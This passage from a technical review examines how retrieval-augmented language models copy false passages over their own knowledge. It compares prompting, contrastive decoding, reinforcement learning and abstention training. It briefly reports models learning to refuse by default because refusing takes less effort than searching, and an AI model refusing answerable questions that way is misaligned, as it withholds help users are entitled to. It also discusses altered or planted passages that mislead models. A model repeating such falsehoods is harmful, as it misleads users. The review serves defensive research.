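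The objection is strongest against estimates of how often copying causes harm. It bears less on whether models copy more when they know less, because Hagström and colleagues did not sort their results by the models' initial confidence. They did record each model's probabilities before it saw the evidence, so a first test of this on real documents would need no new data. The test would have to separate claims the model judged correctly without evidence from those it got wrong, because confidence in a three-way verdict can come from a claim's wording as well as from knowledge of the facts.

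## Reducing harmful copying while keeping useful context

A model copies when the amount $c$ that the context adds to the answer it contains exceeds the recalled answer's lead $r$. Reducing $c$ for every passage would reduce harmful copying, but the model would also lose information from true passages. Changes to the prompt or decoding rule mainly affect $c$. Training can change both $r$ and $c$, and can teach the model to abstain. The system around the model can supply evidence that the model lacks.

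### Changing the prompt

Telling the model which source to use takes almost no effort and can change its behaviour a great deal, as the earlier experiments with instructions showed. But the instruction applies to true and false passages alike.

Systems that retrieve documents for a model often tell it to answer only from those documents, which is meant to stop it from guessing. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested the effect of this instruction on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, using 37 questions about well-known subjects. Without documents, and told to use its own knowledge, the model was right 83.7% of the time. With retrieved documents and the instruction to use only those, it was right 77.6% of the time. When the documents were true but irrelevant, it abstained every time, although it had answered most of the questions correctly without documents. Altering one of the three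 retrieved passages made the model lose 36% of its previously correct answers, and altering all three made it lose 72%.

Some of those losses were abstentions, but an abstention doesn't show that the model detected a problem with the passage. Of the responses that repeated an altered value, 58% also declined to commit to an answer.

Asking a model to abstain when the context is insufficient works when the answer is missing but not when the context contains a false one. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave this instruction to three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. When the retrieved passages lacked the answer, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. When one passage contained a plausible false answer, they answered 41.6%. Of those answers, 63% repeated the false answer and 3% were right. Asking the models to first reason about whether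 the context was sufficient made little difference, probably because a false passage still contains an answer to the question.

### Changing the decoding rule

*Contrastive decoding* compares two sets of predictions and strengthens the difference between them. For copying, the model predicts each token once with the context and once without it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced *context-aware decoding* (CAD) to make models pay more attention to documents that they were ignoring. If $z_{\text{with}}$ and $z_{\text{without}}$ are the two sets of logits, CAD draws the next token from

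$$\text{softmax}\bigl[(1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{with}} - \alpha\,z_{\text{without}}\bigr]$$

An $\alpha$ of 0 gives ordinary decoding. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for knowledge conflicts.

The effect is easy to see with two candidate answers. Without the context, the stored answer leads by $r$, and with it by $r - c$, where $c$ now includes any weakening of recall. CAD turns the lead into

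$$(1+\alpha)(r-c) - \alpha r = r - (1+\alpha)\,c$$

So CAD multiplies the copying term by $1+\alpha$ and leaves recall alone. Suppose a model's stored answer is that Argentina has won two World Cups, and a passage correctly gives the number as three. The same model knows that the capital of France is Paris, and a passage gives it as Lyon. In both cases, let $r$ be 4 and $c$ be 3:

| $\alpha$ | Lead of the stored answer | Chance of "three" (right) | Chance of "Lyon" (wrong) |
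|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (context ignored) | 4 | 2% | 2% |
| −0.5 | 2.5 | 8% | 8% |
| 0 (ordinary decoding) | 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 62% | 62% |
| 1 | −2 | 88% | 88% |

The last two columns are identical because the formula doesn't depend on whether the passage is true. Fixed-strength steering vectors have the same limitation.

This affects how the published gains should be interpreted. Among other tests, Shi and colleagues used NQ-Swap, a set of passages altered by Longpre and colleagues, in which the "right" answer is the false name in the passage. CAD raised LLaMA-30B's score from 9.6% to 37.7%. That is useful if the passage corrects outdated knowledge, but if the passage is false, the model gives the false answer almost four times as often. CAD also raised the score on the original, true passages, from 23.8% to 34.0%.

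### Setting the weight by conflict or entropy

A fixed weight also distorts answers when the passage and the model agree. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) therefore developed *AdaCAD*, which sets $\alpha$ separately for each token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions with and without context. This measure is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. The researchers edited passages to agree with Llama3-70B's own answers. On these passages, CAD lowered the model's accuracy from 88% to 64%, while AdaCAD lowered it only to 86%. When passages contradicted the model's answers, ordinary decoding gave the passage's answer 52% of the time, AdaCAD 63% and CAD 80%.

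Across four base models and six question sets, Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 14.2 percentage points over CAD and 2.4 over ordinary decoding. Nearly all of the gain over ordinary decoding comes from NQ-Swap. Averaging their figures for the other five sets gives a gain of 0.2 points.

*Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces COIECD, a method that looks for conflict in individual tokens. Roughly, it treats a token as a sign of conflict when how surprising the token is given the context, $-\log p_{\text{with}}$, is far from the entropy of the model's predictions without context. With the paper's setting of $\alpha = 1$, such tokens get the CAD score and all others keep their ordinary score. On Natural Questions, LLaMA2-13B's accuracy with COIECD rose from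 38.5% to 39.9% when passage and memory conflicted and fell from 73.1% to 72.4% when they agreed. CAD did slightly better when they conflicted (40.5%) but much worse when they agreed (67.5%).

Both methods estimate how much the two sources disagree, not which one is right. In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) identified which facts each model had learned, then tested the consequences of this limitation. The table shows how often Llama3-8B gave exactly the right answer.

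| Decoding | Model wrong, passage right | Model right, passage wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.5% | 4.5% | 64.8% |
| CAD | 21.8% | 0.8% | 21.3% |
| COIECD | 30.3% | 1.8% | 35.0% |
| AdaCAD | 51.5% | 3.3% | 48.5% |
| ARR | 75.0% | 33.3% | 76.8% |

The contrastive methods did worse than ordinary decoding even when the passage was right, partly because their answers were the wrong length. Llama3-8B often gave the right answer but then kept copying from the passage, which exact-match scoring counts as wrong. Qwen2.5-7B cut answers short, giving "Greenland" instead of "Greenland shark". Outputs that run on or stop early are a sign that the contrast is too strong.

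ARR, the method of Jiang and colleagues, can also move predictions back towards recall, which corresponds to a negative $\alpha$. At each token, it compares the model's highest probability with the context to its highest probability without it. ARR strengthens the context's influence if the context has made the model more confident, and weakens that influence otherwise. When the models knew a fact but the passage was false, accuracy rose from 1–5% to 16–33%. When the model was wrong and the passage right, accuracy fell by only 2 to 4 points in the three models other than Llama3-8B.

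This rule doesn't protect against a wrong passage when the model hasn't learned the fact. As in the earlier *Supercock* example, the passage makes such a model more confident in whichever director it names, and ARR would increase that confidence further, whether or not the name was right. Jiang and colleagues left out cases where both the model and the passage are wrong, so their benchmark can't show this failure.

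All these methods need the model's logits, which many commercial services don't provide, and roughly double the computation. A wider comparison, *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), suggests that none is a safe default. It tested seven techniques, including prompting, fine-tuning, COIECD and suppressing attention heads, on up to 11 models. On Natural Questions and the fact-checking set DRUID, techniques that improved the use of relevant passages tended to make models worse at ignoring irrelevant ones, and the average net gain was close to zero. Prompting was among the most stable techniques. Prompting, fine-tuning and one of the attention-head methods brought nearly every model to a perfect score on one-sentence falsehoods, but gains on realistic text were not comparable. The scores counted following a contradicting passage as success, so they measure how closely models follow the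 context, not how accurate they are.

### Training a model to choose a source

Training can reward the model for being right, whichever source it used. Knowledgeable-R1, the method in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025), does this by reinforcement learning, which makes answers more probable if they earn a higher reward:

1. The model answers each question several times without a passage and several times with one. Correct answers earn a reward.
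2. The method puts the passage in front of the answers that the model wrote without it, and compares their rewards with those of the answers written with the passage.
3. If the closed-book answers did better, training makes the model more likely to give them even when it sees the passage.
4. If they did worse, the method multiplies their penalty by a factor that can fall to 0.01. Otherwise, a run of helpful passages would teach the model to stop using recall.

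Ordinary reinforcement learning with passages lacks steps 2 to 4, so it rewards recall only when the model happens to ignore the passage.

The experiments used ConFiQA, a set of questions with true and altered passages, in equal numbers during training. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on the part of ConFiQA with multiple conflicts. "Known" means that the untrained model answered correctly without a passage. (The untrained model's two figures for unknown facts follow from its overall accuracy and its accuracy on known facts.)

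| Training | Known, true passage | Known, false passage | Unknown, true passage | Unknown, false passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 19.8% | 59.6% | 4.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 93.2% | 46.5% | 72.2% | 10.4% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 95.2% | 79.6% | 69.1% | 22.6% |

The method's large gain comes when the model knows the fact and the passage is false, as the design intends. On simpler questions from the same collection, its gain over ordinary reinforcement learning in this case was only 3.5 points (66.0% against 62.5%). Both tests used the kind of altered passage that the model had seen in training, so it may partly have learned to recognise them. However, the method still beat ordinary reinforcement learning on false passages when only 1% of the training passages were false, which makes it less likely that the model had learned a habit of distrusting passages.

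The model was right 22.6% of the time in the last column, where it had failed without a passage and the passage lacked the right answer. It probably knew some of these facts, since a model that fails once without a passage may succeed on another attempt. Training may also have improved its recall or reasoning. Still, more than three quarters of its answers in that column were not right, and the method does not reward admitting ignorance.

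### Training a model to abstain

Standard reinforcement learning discourages abstention. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) points out that if a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, guessing is never worse than abstaining. The models it tested abstained less than 1% of the time, even when the prompt announced a large penalty for mistakes. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ and abstaining earns 0. A model that is right with probability $p$ gains by answering only if

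$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with $\lambda = 9$, when it is more than 90% sure. A heavier penalty therefore reduces errors but also makes the model withhold some right answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found the same trade-off when varying the reward for abstaining.

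Models can also learn to refuse by default, especially when they have to search for evidence, because refusing takes less work than searching. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) counters this by setting a higher reward for refusing questions the model usually fails, and by lowering the reward for refusing, below zero if necessary, when the model refuses too often.

Other methods train the model to abstain only when neither its own knowledge nor the retrieved passages contain the answer. *Divide-Then-Align* (2025) does this by first sorting questions according to which of these sources contain the answer. *ERA* (2026) sorts questions in a similar way to build pairs of preferred and rejected responses. When the model can answer from its own knowledge, that answer is preferred, even if the passages are unhelpful, and "I don't know" is among the rejected responses. When neither source contains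 the answer, the rejected responses include even the correct answer, because the model could only have guessed it. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model of 3 billion parameters to name the missing information when it abstains, so the user knows what to look for.

A model trained to abstain can fail to do so when the prompt changes. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half the training prompts included an instruction to answer "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the test prompts left out this instruction, accuracy on those questions fell to zero. Developers should therefore test abstention with the exact prompt they will deploy.

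### Why a model cannot check a fact it never learned

Training gives the model a rule for using what it knows, but the rule only works if the model has relevant knowledge. For example, two passages might differ only in whether Gus Trikonis or David Nutter is given as the director of *Supercock*. If the model has learned nothing that favours either name, its logits, entropy and activations contain nothing that separates the true passage from the false one, so any rule based on them has to treat both passages the same way.

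Suppose 90% of passages are right and the model accepts a share $a$ of them on unknown facts. It then gives a right answer on $0.9a$ of the questions and a wrong one on $0.1a$. Making the model more cautious lowers both numbers, but 10% of the answers it gives are still wrong.

A model can sometimes use related knowledge to spot a false claim in its context, even when it doesn't know the right answer. If it doesn't know who directed a film, it may still know that the person the context names as director died before the film was made. It may also have learned that some kinds of source are unreliable. Such cues help it catch careless errors, but not carefully planted falsehoods. When there are no such cues, the model needs outside evidence to check the claim.

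### Comparing with a closed-book answer

A system can get that evidence selectively by finding out first whether the model had an answer of its own:

1. Ask the question several times without the passage, in different words, and record whether the answers agree.
2. Ask again with the passage.
3. If the answer stays the same, keep it, though the passage and the model may share an error.
4. If the answer changes and the first one was consistent, treat this as a conflict. Check the passage, or show the user both answers.
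5. If the answer changes and the first one was weak, look for a second source that is independent of the first.

Setiawan tested a simpler version in which the model abstained if its closed-book answer differed from the passage's answer and it had reported confidence of at least 50 out of 100. This reduced the share of misleading questions that the models answered from 41.6% to 13.3%, but also discarded many correct answers. Many of those were kept when, instead of comparing answers, a separate model checked whether any passage contradicted the closed-book answer. That check failed when the passage supported a wrong closed-book answer.

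In both versions, the system kept the passage's answer if the closed-book answer was weak, so it had no protection against errors in the passage about facts the model didn't know. Step 5 is meant to fix this.

Suppose two sources are each right 90% of the time and err independently. Then both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%. Even if they always gave the same answer when both were wrong, an answer they agreed on would be right in 81 of 82 cases, or about 99%. They disagree on the other 18%, where the system must consult a third source or abstain. If the second source took its answer from the first, the answer is still only 90% reliable. Two passages from the same database may not be independent either, since whoever can alter one may be able to alter both.

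This method requires at least one extra answer per question and often another search. Most of these searches would be for obscure facts, where the model's answer differs from the passage much more often than for famous ones.

### Testing a remedy in four cells

A remedy can look good because the test leaves out the cases it harms. An evaluation should therefore cover known and unknown facts, each with a true and a false passage:

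| | True passage | False passage |
|---|---|---|
| **Known fact** | The model should answer correctly. Abstaining is a loss. | The model should keep its stored answer or report the conflict. |
| **Unknown fact** | The model should use the passage. | The model should abstain or ask for another source. |

The two cells for unknown facts should be judged together, because a model with no evidence beyond the passage can't behave differently in them. A remedy that makes the model abstain more when the passage is false (bottom right) will usually make it abstain more when the passage is true (bottom left), unless the remedy adds outside evidence or the false passages contain clues that they are false.

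A single closed-book answer doesn't reliably show whether a model knows a fact. *UniKnow* (2025) samples several answers and counts a fact as known if at least 70% are right and as unknown if none are. Facts in between should form a separate group, since a small change in copying matters most there. The true and false passages should cover the same questions in the same style. Setiawan could make a clean false passage for only 202 of 500 questions from Natural Questions, so comparing those 202 with all 500 true passages could show a difference caused by the questions rather than the passages. The results for each cell should list right answers, copied falsehoods, other errors and abstentions separately.

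With all four cells, a practitioner can work out which remedy suits a particular system. In the ConFiQA results above, about a quarter of the facts were known. Over known and unknown facts together, ordinary reinforcement learning was right on 77.4% of questions with true passages and 19.7% with false ones, while Knowledgeable-R1 was right on 75.5% and 37.3%. If a share $f$ of the passages is false, Knowledgeable-R1 gives more right answers when

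$$17.6\,f > 1.85\,(1-f)$$

which means when more than about 9.5% of the passages are false. With a cleaner source of documents, ordinary reinforcement learning would answer slightly more questions correctly, but it would leave the model much easier to mislead about facts it knows.
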